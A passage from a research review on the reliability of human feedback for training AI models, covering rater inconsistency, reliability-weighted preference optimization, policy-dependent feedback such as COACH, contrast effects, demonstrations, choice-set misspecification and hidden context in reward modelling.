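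Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these tests to two datasets of absolute ratings. One was PRISM, with its slider scores from 1 to 100. The other was *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. The scale gave a question about the weather as an example of 0 and one about child trafficking as an example of 100. Neither dataset can show whether comparisons would have been more stable.

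PRISM includes 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same answer from the same chatbot were at least 15 points apart.

| Classification | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | A friendly reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Error in the task | A reply that only repeated the user's words got 47 and 1 | 4 |
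| Genuine but unsettled | A reply that agreed with a political remark got 63 and 85 | 1 |

The classification depends on the researchers' own view of the content. They counted all 18 inconsistencies about greetings such as "Hello" and other small talk as non-attitudes because they could not imagine anyone having a real preference about such content. They examined only inconsistent cases, so the 44 cases don't show how often people rated identical answers alike.

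The range and rank of the surrounding answers could also explain some of the change, even if the participant had a clear opinion. PRISM's participants rated answers side by side, first from different chatbots and then, as *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* describes, two at a time from the chatbot they had rated highest. A greeting may therefore have appeared beside a better reply on one occasion and a worse one on another. Some identical answers may even have appeared together on one screen.

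PluriHarms compares people's ratings of three pairs of requests that, in the researchers' view, differed only in wording. A person's two ratings of a pair differed by at most 15 points in 71% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to the similar request paired with it. But the average ratings of these two requests also differed by 15 points. The first mentioned "ignoring alarms" and the second maximizing power output, so people may have seen a real difference.

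### Noise or unusual views

The paper's most prominent result is that removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests and moves average ratings by more than 13 points. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues needed another measure of inconsistency. They grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

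inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected in random sets of her ratings

A value well below 1 means that a rater gives similar scores to requests on the same theme. But the requests were chosen to range from harmless to clearly harmful, and those on one theme can deserve very different scores. Suppose one rater gives 10 to a question about supporting a friend who self-harms and 95 to a request for self-harm methods, while another gives both 90. The first rater's scores vary more within the theme, but that may be because she read the requests more carefully.

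The two headline figures also need correcting. The 13 points are the difference between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, so removing one half moves the overall average only about half as far, or 6.6 points. The 18.6% figure for reversed verdicts appears to be the sum of two results from simulated panels of five raters. Panels drawn only from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11%), and panels drawn only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11 (7%).

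An effect on 11% of verdicts would still matter, so it is important to know which raters the filter removes. Less consistent raters tended to see less harm, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm rating. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent answers bias the data towards permissiveness, but the correlation could equally mean that the filter removes people who are more permissive.

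Li and colleagues found that more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower harm ratings, though personal traits explained only 2.3% of the variation on their own. These traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so the filter doesn't single out one demographic group. But it favours a stricter view of harm. Without repeated ratings, it is impossible to tell whether the people it removes were wavering or making finer distinctions.

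Filters that remove people for disagreeing with others have a similar problem. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three common filters on two datasets in which earlier quality checks had identified careless or dishonest raters ("spammers"). Removing more than about 5% of raters moved the average answer away from the genuine raters' average, because the filters often removed honest dissenters. Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. The few who stood out tended to give the same answer every time, so they would pass a test that checks consistency by repeating items.

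*The Consensus Trap* (2026) makes a related criticism of agreement scores such as Krippendorff's alpha, which a project can raise by removing the people who disagree. *NUTMEG* (2025) proposes a statistical model that reduces noise but keeps genuine disagreements between groups.

Repeated items would at least separate raters who waver from those with firm but unusual views. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater. If the task is to compare two answers, that is enough to catch only the least consistent raters. Suppose a developer keeps only the raters who make the same choice in at least 14 of 20 repeated pairs. About 6% of raters who choose at random would pass, and about 21% of those who normally repeat three-quarters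 of their choices would fail.

### Weighting feedback by reliability

A gentler approach keeps every rater but gives unreliable judgments less weight in training. Ghafouri and colleagues propose multiplying each rater's share of the training error by a consistency score, but say it is still unknown whether this improves reward models. Two other 2026 papers tested forms of weighting, though neither measured whether people agree with themselves.

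Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate reliability from agreement between raters. Their method guesses the true preference for each pair from the votes, estimates how often each rater matches these guesses, and then updates the guesses to count reliable raters more. It repeats these steps until the results settle. Each pair then gets a weight that depends on how strongly the reliable raters agree:

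consistency = 1 + P × log₂ P + (1 − P) × log₂(1 − P)

P is the reliability-weighted share of votes for one answer. With five equally reliable raters, a 5–0 vote has a consistency of 1 and a 3–2 vote has a consistency of 0.03. Another formula turns these consistency values into weights between 0.5 and 1, so a disputed pair still counts at least half as much as a unanimous one.

The researchers trained chatbots with direct preference optimization (DPO) on 10,461 pairs judged by 227 people. Their method raised a Llama 3 model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, from 43.7% to 46.6%, but lowered a Qwen 2.5 model's from 78.2% to 77.1%. Most of Llama's gain came from the revised preferences, since it reached 45.4% without the weights. With the weights but without the reliability estimates, it reached only 42.5%.

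Ties make up 29% of pairs in the revised preferences, up from 12%, and training leaves them out. Dropping disputed pairs may well help a chatbot answer difficult prompts, but for questions of harm or politics, it could discard the disagreements that matter most. The method assumes that each pair has one true preference, so a rater who firmly holds a minority view looks unreliable.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, instead give each comparison its own weight, w:

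probability of the recorded choice = w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the chatbot being trained assigns to the recorded choice. A weight of 1 keeps the label as recorded, 0.5 ignores it and 0 reverses it. The method leaves most weights at 1 and lowers the weight of a label when p is very low. The researchers flipped some labels at random, trained chatbots on the result, and used another AI model to compare them with a chatbot trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. They also tested PLC-DPO, an earlier method that partly reverses every label.

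| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | With reliability weights | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 52.8% | 53.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.4% | 53.7% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 55.1% | 54.0% |

Both methods kept the win rate from falling, but apparently not by identifying the flipped labels. The reliability weights identified only about 30% of the flipped labels and wrongly lowered the weight of 11% to 13% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO did just as well, though its corrections were no more likely to fall on flipped labels than on correct ones. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels were flipped, so part of the benefit may come from treating all labels as slightly less reliable.

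Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such method can detect from one judgment per pair. Suppose a label is as likely to be flipped as correct, and someone knows the true scores of both answers. Her best guess about whether the label is flipped is still wrong with probability

1 / (1 + exp(|d|))

where d is the difference between the two scores. This is 12% for a gap of 2 points, 27% for a gap of 1, and 50% for two equally good answers. On close calls, then, no weighting scheme can reliably tell a flipped label from a genuine preference unless someone judges the pair again.

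## Demonstrations and live ratings given to a learning agent

Asking a rater to judge the same item twice shows whether she is consistent, provided nothing relevant has changed in between. But when she trains a robot or a game-playing program live, the learner changes. She may praise a move early on and criticize the same move an hour later because she now expects better, even if her opinion of the move is the same.

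MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people do this. Online participants trained a virtual dog to walk across a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. They first learned that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs avoided them by an unnecessarily long route, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. After each step, the participant moved a slider between −50 and 50, labelled with punishments such as a mild electric shock and rewards such as treats.

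None of this affected the dog's behavior, because its three walks were scripted. The first two walks varied between groups, but the third was always "alright". The researchers compared the groups' feedback on the first step of the third walk, a step that was identical in every group.

| First two walks | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad, so the dog seems to improve | 9.8 | 24 |
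| Alright, so it stays the same | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good, so it seems to get worse | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen the dog improve gave significantly higher feedback than either other group. People praised or punished the same step depending on what the dog had done before.

The paper doesn't report how many people took part, and the average praise for the improving dog was only just significantly above zero. Part of the effect may come from telling people in advance how good their dog was. Oddly, the unchanging dog received the lowest feedback of all, though not significantly lower than the dog that got worse. If people simply compared each step with the dog's usual behaviour, the unchanging dog should have received about zero. Perhaps people lost patience with it because it had already ignored their scolding twice.

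### How COACH treats feedback

Most earlier training methods assumed that feedback depends only on the action. MacGlashan and colleagues instead designed a method called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which interprets feedback as an estimate of the action's advantage:

advantage = value of taking this action now − average value of the learner's current behaviour

Both values assume that the learner afterwards keeps behaving as it does now. Suppose a dog reaches a junction with three routes home. The route through the flower bed is worth 0, the detour 6 and the direct path 10.

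| Stage of training | Flower bed | Detour | Direct path | Average value | Advantage of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 20% | 0% | 1.2 | +4.8 |
| Middle | 0% | 100% | 0% | 6 | 0 |
| Late | 0% | 20% | 80% | 9.2 | −3.2 |

The detour is always worth 6, but a trainer who gives feedback in this way will at first praise the dog for taking it, then say nothing, and finally scold the dog. Professional animal trainers learn to do much the same. Once the dog always takes the best route, no action has a positive advantage, so the praise stops. Other researchers had often noticed that trainers give less feedback as a learner improves. Fatigue could explain that decline, but it can't easily explain a switch from praise to punishment.

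COACH changes the learner's behaviour after each piece of feedback by this rule:

change = learning rate × feedback × (gradient of the action's probability / the action's probability)

The gradient is the direction in which to adjust the learner's settings to make the action more likely. Positive feedback makes the action more common, negative feedback makes it rarer, and zero feedback has no effect. Dividing by the probability keeps frequent actions from gaining extra weight just because the trainer sees them more often. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that the learner will reach a local optimum (a point where no small change helps) if the feedback equals the advantage on average. However, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can behave sub-optimally even with advantage feedback. They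 proved that a modified version converges with this and two other kinds of feedback.

Without a baseline, a reward can discourage the action it was meant to encourage, as happened with a small wheeled robot trained with TAMER. This older method treats feedback as a fixed score to predict, then picks the action with the highest predicted score. The researchers rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying put near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view it correctly stayed, so they gave it one more reward, and it drove off. The single reward was less than TAMER had come to predict for staying, so the predicted score for staying fell below that for driving. COACH avoids this problem because any positive feedback strengthens the action.

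In a simulated grid task, COACH learned best when the feedback was the advantage, while TAMER failed to improve in 29% of runs. But a program computed this feedback with the formula that COACH assumes. When the program instead gave each action a fixed score, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. The wheeled robot learned five behaviours with COACH in under two minutes each, including two it couldn't learn with TAMER, though the only trainer was one of the researchers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to learning from raw images in Minecraft.

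The moving baseline is a scale shift, since it lowers the scores of all actions at the junction by the same amount. Comparing two actions should remove it. Late in training, the direct path has an advantage of 0.8 and the detour has one of −3.2, a difference of 4, the same as at every earlier stage. In theory, this is the strongest support for the claim that comparisons resist context. The shift cancels exactly only if the values of the routes stay fixed, and they may change if the learner also gets better or worse at what comes after the junction. MacGlashan and colleagues didn't ask anyone to compare actions, so their experiment can't show whether comparisons remove the shift with real trainers.

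### Ratings after a better or worse agent

A trainer might deliberately reward improvement, but a rater's standards can also shift unintentionally. Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, recruited 900 people online to rate recordings of programs playing the Atari games Pong, Beam Rider and Breakout. In each of six experiments, people first saw a weak, middling or strong player and then rated a middling one from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("excellent"). Ratings from people who had seen no other player served as the baseline.

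In all three games, people rated the middling player higher after seeing a weak player and lower after seeing a strong one. The published test statistics imply moderate effects. If we compare one person who had just seen a weak player with one who had seen no other player, the first gave the higher rating 66% to 69% of the time, counting ties as half, where chance would give 50%. In the same comparison, a person who had just seen a strong player gave the lower rating 63% to 66% of the time.

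In another test with Pong, people could see the game score, which gave them an objective reference. They still rated the middling player higher after watching a weak one, but the drop in its rating after a strong one was smaller and no longer significant. The known reference therefore only partly removed the effect of the previous player, as in the speech tests with anchor samples.

These participants rated recordings rather than training an agent, so contrast alone may explain part of the virtual dog result. In both experiments, people gave the same performance a lower score when earlier performance had been better, and this pattern matters more to a learning algorithm than its cause. Ramesh and colleagues call it a bias, while MacGlashan and colleagues regard it as useful information about improvement. It misleads a method that relies on fixed scores, but a method like COACH may be able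 to use it.

Ramesh and colleagues also report that contrast effects can reduce an agent's performance by up to 98%. This figure comes from a simulation in which a program took the game's true rewards and shrank them as the agent's best score rose. These are the agents' average results near the end of training under four of the seven simulated trainers:

| Simulated trainer | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders | Beam Rider |
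|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards unchanged | 15.4 | 24.2 | 83.1 | 489.4 |
| Gradual shrinking, updated once halfway | 16.0 | 40.9 | 99.8 | 988.5 |
| Steep shrinking, updated once halfway | 4.1 | 0.4 | 57.2 | 121.9 |
| Gradual shrinking, updated at every new best score | −20.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 527.5 |

The mildest version gave better results than unchanged rewards in every game. Agents usually did worse when the rewards shrank steeply or changed with every new best score. Ramesh and colleagues don't link the amount of shrinking to the moderate shifts in the human ratings. The simulation therefore shows that shrinking rewards can ruin training, but not that human contrast effects would.

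### Showing a task and just doing it

Demonstrations have no scale that could shift, but circumstances can change what the person does. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, compared people who performed a task with people who performed it for an observer to learn from. They expected the second group to choose routes that reveal the goal, and modelled this as

probability of showing a route ∝ (probability that an observer would infer the right goal from it)^α

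Suppose two equally short routes lead to the kitchen, but the first also leads towards the bathroom. An observer would guess the right goal half the time after seeing someone take the first route and 80% of the time after seeing them take the second. Someone who just wants to get to the kitchen has no reason to prefer either route. According to the model, someone who is teaching takes the second route 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) = 62% of the time if α = 1, and 80% of the time if α = 3.

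In the first experiment, 60 people moved across a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The others, who acted as teachers, earned one for helping a partner who would later see their moves. For the two goals where one route could be more revealing than another, the teachers chose the more revealing route in an average of 1.82 of three rounds, compared with 1.05 for the non-teachers.

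In the second experiment, another 60 people crossed coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. The teachers went out of their way to step on different safe colours, and some walked back and forth between them. On average they returned to a square 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for people who were just doing the task. Both groups earned about the same number of points. A standard algorithm that infers rewards from behaviour learned the true values of the tiles better from the teachers' routes than from the other group's, although it assumes that nobody is teaching.

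The purpose of a demonstration is therefore part of its context. A developer who mixes recordings of ordinary work with recordings made for teaching should label each kind. The context effect helped here because the algorithm inferred the reason behind the moves. A robot that merely copied them would also copy the walking back and forth.

Another change of context hardly affected demonstrations. In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) had pairs of people play a game in which one person, the learner, steered a robot to collect objects. Each object's value depended on its colour and shape, and the learner had to work out how. The other person, the teacher, saw the values and helped after each round, either by sending chat messages or by playing the same round while the learner watched. Only some teachers could also see the colours and shapes on the learner's screen.

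| Average final score of the learner | Teacher sees colours and shapes | Teacher sees only values |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also scored 59, so chat was practically useless when the teacher couldn't see what the learner saw. Demonstrations worked equally well whether or not the teacher could see this, because most demonstrators collected as many points as they could, which doesn't require knowing what the learner sees. But demonstrations were imprecise. When a teacher picks up a pink circle, the learner can't tell whether pink objects, circles or only pink circles are valuable, and learners who watched demonstrations tended to favour circles of every colour.

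This result complicates the conjecture that context affects feedback more when the format is more open. Demonstrations and chat both give people a lot of freedom, but the missing information hurt only chat. However, the learners were people, and nobody gave ratings or comparisons.

In their 2024 framework, Metz and colleagues predict that demonstrations vary most and comparisons least. Testing this requires the same people to repeat both kinds of feedback under the same conditions. Neither Ho and colleagues nor Sumers and colleagues did this. In the results with the coloured tiles, people with the same goal demonstrated it very differently, but this was because they had different instructions, not because of random variation.

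### Feedback as a choice from a set

To learn from a demonstration, a robot has to consider what else the person could have done. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that the same is true of most kinds of feedback. In their formalism, the person chooses from a set of options and tends to pick the one with the highest reward:

P(option) = exp(β × reward of the option) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all options in the set

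The number β describes how reliably she chooses the best option. At 0 she chooses at random, and at very high values she almost always picks it. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. The learner also needs a rule that translates each option into behaviour, because an instruction or a press of the off switch has no reward in itself.

| Feedback | What the learner assumes the person chose between |
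|---|---|
| Comparison | The two recordings shown |
| Demonstration | Every way she could have performed the task |
| Physical correction | Every push she could have given the robot |
| Off switch | The robot stopping where it is, or carrying on |
| Praise or punishment | What the robot did, or what she expected it to do |

The last row expresses the hidden baseline as a comparison. Suppose the dog takes the detour worth 6. With β = 1, a trainer who expects behaviour worth 1.2 will praise it 99% of the time, but one who expects 9.2 will praise it only 4% of the time. The robot observes only one side of this comparison, because the other is the trainer's private expectation.

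Demonstrations can be so informative because they are chosen from a far larger set of options than comparisons are. A comparison rules out rewards under which the rejected recording would be better, whereas a demonstration counts against every reward under which some other behaviour would have been better. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were most useful early on, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were most useful later, for fine-tuning. But Jeon and colleagues warn that the learner may be wrong about a set of options it can't observe.

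### When the learner assumes the wrong options

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) illustrate this with a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed the cheaper, larger bag. A robot that assumes she considered both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging.

A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the robot starts with equal probabilities that she wants good value or flashy packaging. The bag that suits her taste has a reward of 2, the other has a reward of 0, and β = 1.

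| | If she wants value | If she likes flashy packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of buying the flashy bag if she saw both | 12% | 88% |
| Chance of buying it if she saw only that bag | 100% | 100% |

If she saw only the flashy bag, her purchase is no evidence of whether she likes the packaging, and the robot should stay at 50%. If the robot wrongly assumes that she saw both, it becomes 88% sure that she likes the packaging after one purchase and 99.8% sure after three. More data would average out random mistakes, but it makes this error worse.

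Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who demonstrated routes across small grids with patches of lava, and a robot that inferred her preferences from those routes. The robot's model of her assumed a different set of possible routes from the one she could choose from. They calculated how much reward the robot lost compared with one whose model had the correct set.

| Best route available to the person? | Robot's assumed set | Average loss |
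|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly overlaps with hers | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | 0.228 |
| No | Partly overlaps with hers | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so the mistake often had no effect on what the robot did. If the person could demonstrate the best route, the errors were harmless on average. The large figure in the last row comes from a few very large losses, the highest being 24.7. In one such case, the person had only two routes to choose from, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set of routes contained her choice and several shorter routes with less lava, but not the worse route she had rejected. The robot therefore concluded that she wanted a long walk through lava, when she wanted to avoid it.

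Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err on the side of assuming too many options. Their averages make this reasonable advice, but the peanut robot also assumed too many. They drew most of the option sets at random, so the experiment doesn't show how often robots are wrong about the options real demonstrators have.

This could easily happen with a chatbot. Someone who has five minutes to write an example answer may write three sentences, and a method that assumes she could have written anything will infer that she prefers short answers. The time limit is external context unless the developer records it. Comparisons are much less prone to this error because both options are on the screen, though a rater who skims the second answer is also choosing from a smaller set than the developer assumes.

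### Testing the formats on learning robots

In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) had 20 people with no experience of the tasks train simulated robots using both ratings and comparisons. Each person trained one of three robots: a runner, a swimmer or a hopper that had to do a backflip. They spent 30 minutes rating single clips of one to two seconds as good or bad and another 30 minutes comparing pairs of such clips, with the two sessions in random order. The robot kept learning while they worked.

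The method turns ratings into rewards using cutoffs. If someone calls 60 of 100 clips good, the model sets the cutoff so that the 60 clips with the highest predicted rewards count as good. A stricter person who calls only 30 good gets a higher cutoff. This adjusts for differences in strictness between raters, and people often cite those differences as a reason to prefer comparisons. But one cutoff applies to all the clips collected so far. If a trainer's standards rise as the robot improves, she may call a clip good at the start and an equally good one bad at the end, and no single cutoff fits both judgments. White and colleagues name inconsistency over time as an open problem but did not measure it.

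On average, people gave 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons per minute. White and colleagues take this as evidence that ratings are easier and more efficient. But each comparison covers two clips, so people judged 17.4 clips per minute when comparing and 14.0 when rating. Participants did describe comparisons as more demanding and discouraging, although they liked both methods equally. By contrast, Christiano and colleagues, who used similar clips and robots, thought comparisons were easier for people to give consistently.

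The robots trained with ratings did about as well as those trained with comparisons in the running task, and as well or better in swimming. When White and colleagues looked only at the three most successful of the seven trainers, ratings did better in both tasks, but this is weak evidence because they selected the best results afterwards. For the backflip, the researchers themselves judged videos of the best robots and preferred the one trained with ratings. The study suggests that simple ratings can work about as well as comparisons even while the learner is changing. Two categories may not be the best choice, since three to seven worked better than two or eight in a separate test where one of the researchers did the rating.

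*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared more formats but used only simulated feedback. Programs that knew the true rewards or had already mastered the task produced ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (scores for groups of similar situations) and comparisons of such groups. The researchers trained reward models on each type of feedback in ten environments, including simulated robots and highway driving. Other formats often matched or beat ordinary comparisons. The two formats based on groups generally did best, and demonstrations did best for the swimming robot.

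They then added random errors. Reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost much of their correlation with the true reward, while those trained on descriptions lost less. Models trained on demonstrations started with a lower correlation but lost less of it. A high correlation did not guarantee that the robot would perform well, and some reward models that correlated poorly with the true reward still trained robots well.

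These results show how well each format tolerates a given amount of noise, but not how much noise people would add. The researchers deliberately used comparable amounts for all formats. If people's demonstrations vary more than their comparisons, as the 2024 framework predicts, that choice gives demonstrations an unrealistic advantage. The simulated errors were also random and did not depend on the learner's earlier behavior, so they left out the moving baseline that MacGlashan and colleagues found. Metz and colleagues recommend experiments with people to find realistic errors for each format.

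## Open questions and free-text feedback

Simulated errors also leave out the possibility that people may understand the question differently. In their 2024 framework, Metz and colleagues suggested that context has more influence when feedback is more open, but feedback can be open in several ways. "Which is better?" has an open criterion, because the rater decides what counts as better. A comment box allows an open answer, because the rater decides what to say and how to say it. A prompt such as "Write a metaphor about time" is an open task, because many different replies could be equally good.

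Comparisons restrict only the answer. Someone comparing two metaphors can answer only A or B, but the criterion and the task are as open as they would be if she were writing a comment.

### What counts as better

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested whether changing the criterion people had in mind would change their comparisons. Participants first learned the rules of a simple game about a delivery van. Players lose a point for most moves and 50 for hitting a sheep, which ends the game. They gain a point for each coin and 50 for reaching the goal. Participants then compared pairs of short paths, most of them three moves long.

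A path can be better because it has earned more points so far or because it leaves the van in a better position. Suppose two paths start six moves from the goal. One makes a detour for two coins and the other heads for the goal:

| | Points so far | Moves left to the goal | Best possible final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour for coins | −1 | 7 | 42 |
| Towards the goal | −3 | 3 | 44 |

Most RLHF methods assume that people judge paths by the points earned so far. The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards either this criterion or an alternative. The first was to display numbers for one criterion next to the paths, without telling people to use them (about 40 people per group). The second was to teach people to work out one of the criteria, give them practice with feedback, and then ask directly which path was better by that criterion (10 per group). The third was to change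 only the question (9 per group), from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table gives the share of choices that matched each criterion, first in the control group and then in the group that the researchers tried to steer towards that criterion.

| Change | Points so far | Best final score |
|---|---|---|
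| Numbers on display | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training in this game, test in another | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| New question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the numbers and training people had large effects. Rewording the question significantly changed choices only for points so far, and the evidence for this is weak. The researchers excluded 33 of the 60 participants in that experiment for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention, and their test treated several hundred choices as independent although they came from nine people per group.

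The effect of a wording is also hard to predict. The researchers had drafted several questions and voted on which would work best. In a later version of the game, with tunnels that moved the van to a random place, they tried the question about decision-making again, along with a new one, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Neither question significantly moved people towards its intended criterion, but the new one moved them towards the other question's intended criterion.

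The control groups also matter because most feedback comes from people nobody has steered. In the last three experiments, the control groups' choices matched the best final score more often than the points so far. People who had learned to go by the points also agreed with their rule less (4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7) than those who had learned to go by the best final score agreed with theirs (6.3). So a method that assumes people count the points in a clip may misinterpret ordinary comparisons, even from people who know the rules perfectly.

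Everyone in these experiments saw two paths side by side. The second path gave them a reference item but not a criterion. Changing the criterion changes the weights, and comparisons do not cancel that change.

### What people expect of the agent

People may also disagree about what will happen after the clip ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Suppose a fast arrival is worth 10, a slow one 6, and a fall −100. A rater who expects the car to fall off the cliff road 1% of the time values that road at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, and under the Bradley–Terry model she has a 95% chance of preferring it. If she expects a fall 5% of the time, the road's value drops to 4.5 and her chance of preferring it drops to 18%.

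Comparisons could in theory remove the effect of the moving baseline in the virtual dog experiment, because it lowered the score of every action equally. They don't remove the effect of doubts about the driver, which lower the score of only one road.

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect real comparisons. They showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well, another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third group no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, a car drove the same route legally, faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other.

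People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driver (p = 0.015). The effect was modest. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crashes favours caution more about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The researchers analysed 138 of the 259 participants, 46 per group, and used only answers people gave with extremely high confidence. They had reasons for both decisions, but the result would be more convincing if it also held in the full data.

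Correct beliefs about how the agent behaves usually make a rater's feedback more useful, at least in simulation. The researchers trained an agent to cross a grid with a cliff, and varied both how often it moved at random and how often the simulated rater assumed it did. The agent scored highest with a correct assumption in three of four cases. When half its moves were random, it averaged −7.4 if the rater assumed this and −8.5 if the rater assumed none were. But when 10% were random, it did better if the rater assumed none were (3.1 against 1.5).

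They recommend showing raters how the current agent behaves before asking for comparisons. The developer would then know the context behind the raters' judgments, which would otherwise depend on each rater's private expectation of the agent. They add that the clips should be representative, since a developer who hid the failures would be manipulating the raters.

### Averaging over hidden context

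*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects the feedback but isn't an input to the reward model. An unstated criterion or belief is one example. Hidden context is close to external context in the framework by Metz and colleagues. It includes the rater's identity, her mood and the day of the week.

Their main example is a chatbot that advises American school students on college admissions. Students say whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of the students have higher incomes and find the information slightly annoying, while it is very valuable to the other 20%:

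| Students | Share | Value of an answer with the information, compared with one without it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 80% | −1 |
| Lower income | 20% | +10 |

The information has an average value of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, so it does more good than harm. But if everyone chooses according to these values, 80% of comparisons favor the answer without it. A Bradley–Terry model then scores the answer with the information 1.39 points lower, because the comparisons record how many students prefer each answer but not how much they care.

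Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that regression on each person's true values recovers the average, and that no method can always recover it from comparisons alone, however many people make. Ratings therefore have an advantage in theory when context is hidden, but real rating scales may remove it. If everyone gives the answer without the information a 4 out of 5, higher-income students would give the answer with it a 3, and lower-income students could give it no more than a 5, however strongly they preferred it. The average would be 3.4, so the reward model would again learn to leave the information out. The paper also points out that it isn't always wise to follow the people with the strongest feelings.

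The paper also shows that a Bradley–Terry model that averages over groups ranks answers by their Borda count if developers sample all pairs equally often. Borda count is a voting rule that here means an answer's average chance of beating the others. This ranking can contradict the majority. If 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, most raters prefer A, but the model ranks B first because B's average chance of beating the others is 70%, compared with 60% for A.

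| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, but B has the higher average win rate because everyone prefers it to C. The fitted model then predicts that 58% of people would choose B over A. If the developer removes C from the data, A comes first. So a third answer can reverse the learned order of two others even if no rater sees more than two at once. Raters who know this can exploit it. If the 60% who prefer A falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 40% and A would win.

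Developers can create hidden context themselves by merging data, such as the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in Anthropic's public dataset. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each set of comparisons separately and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness |
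|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, without labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The raters had known which criterion to use, but the merged data no longer recorded it. The researchers propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that the answer's score depends on something missing from the data. Ranking answers by the low end of their range cut the jailbreak figure to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only to 66.2%. This makes the reward model more cautious, but it doesn't tell the developer what context is missing.

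### Stating the context

A more direct solution is to write the context down. For the question "Why is the sky blue?", an answer about the scattering of light may be better for a physics student and one about a flashlight better for a five-year-old. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, split the problem into working out the context and then judging the answers in that context. They prove that

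error in the predicted gap ≤ error if the model knew the context + change caused by guessing the wrong context

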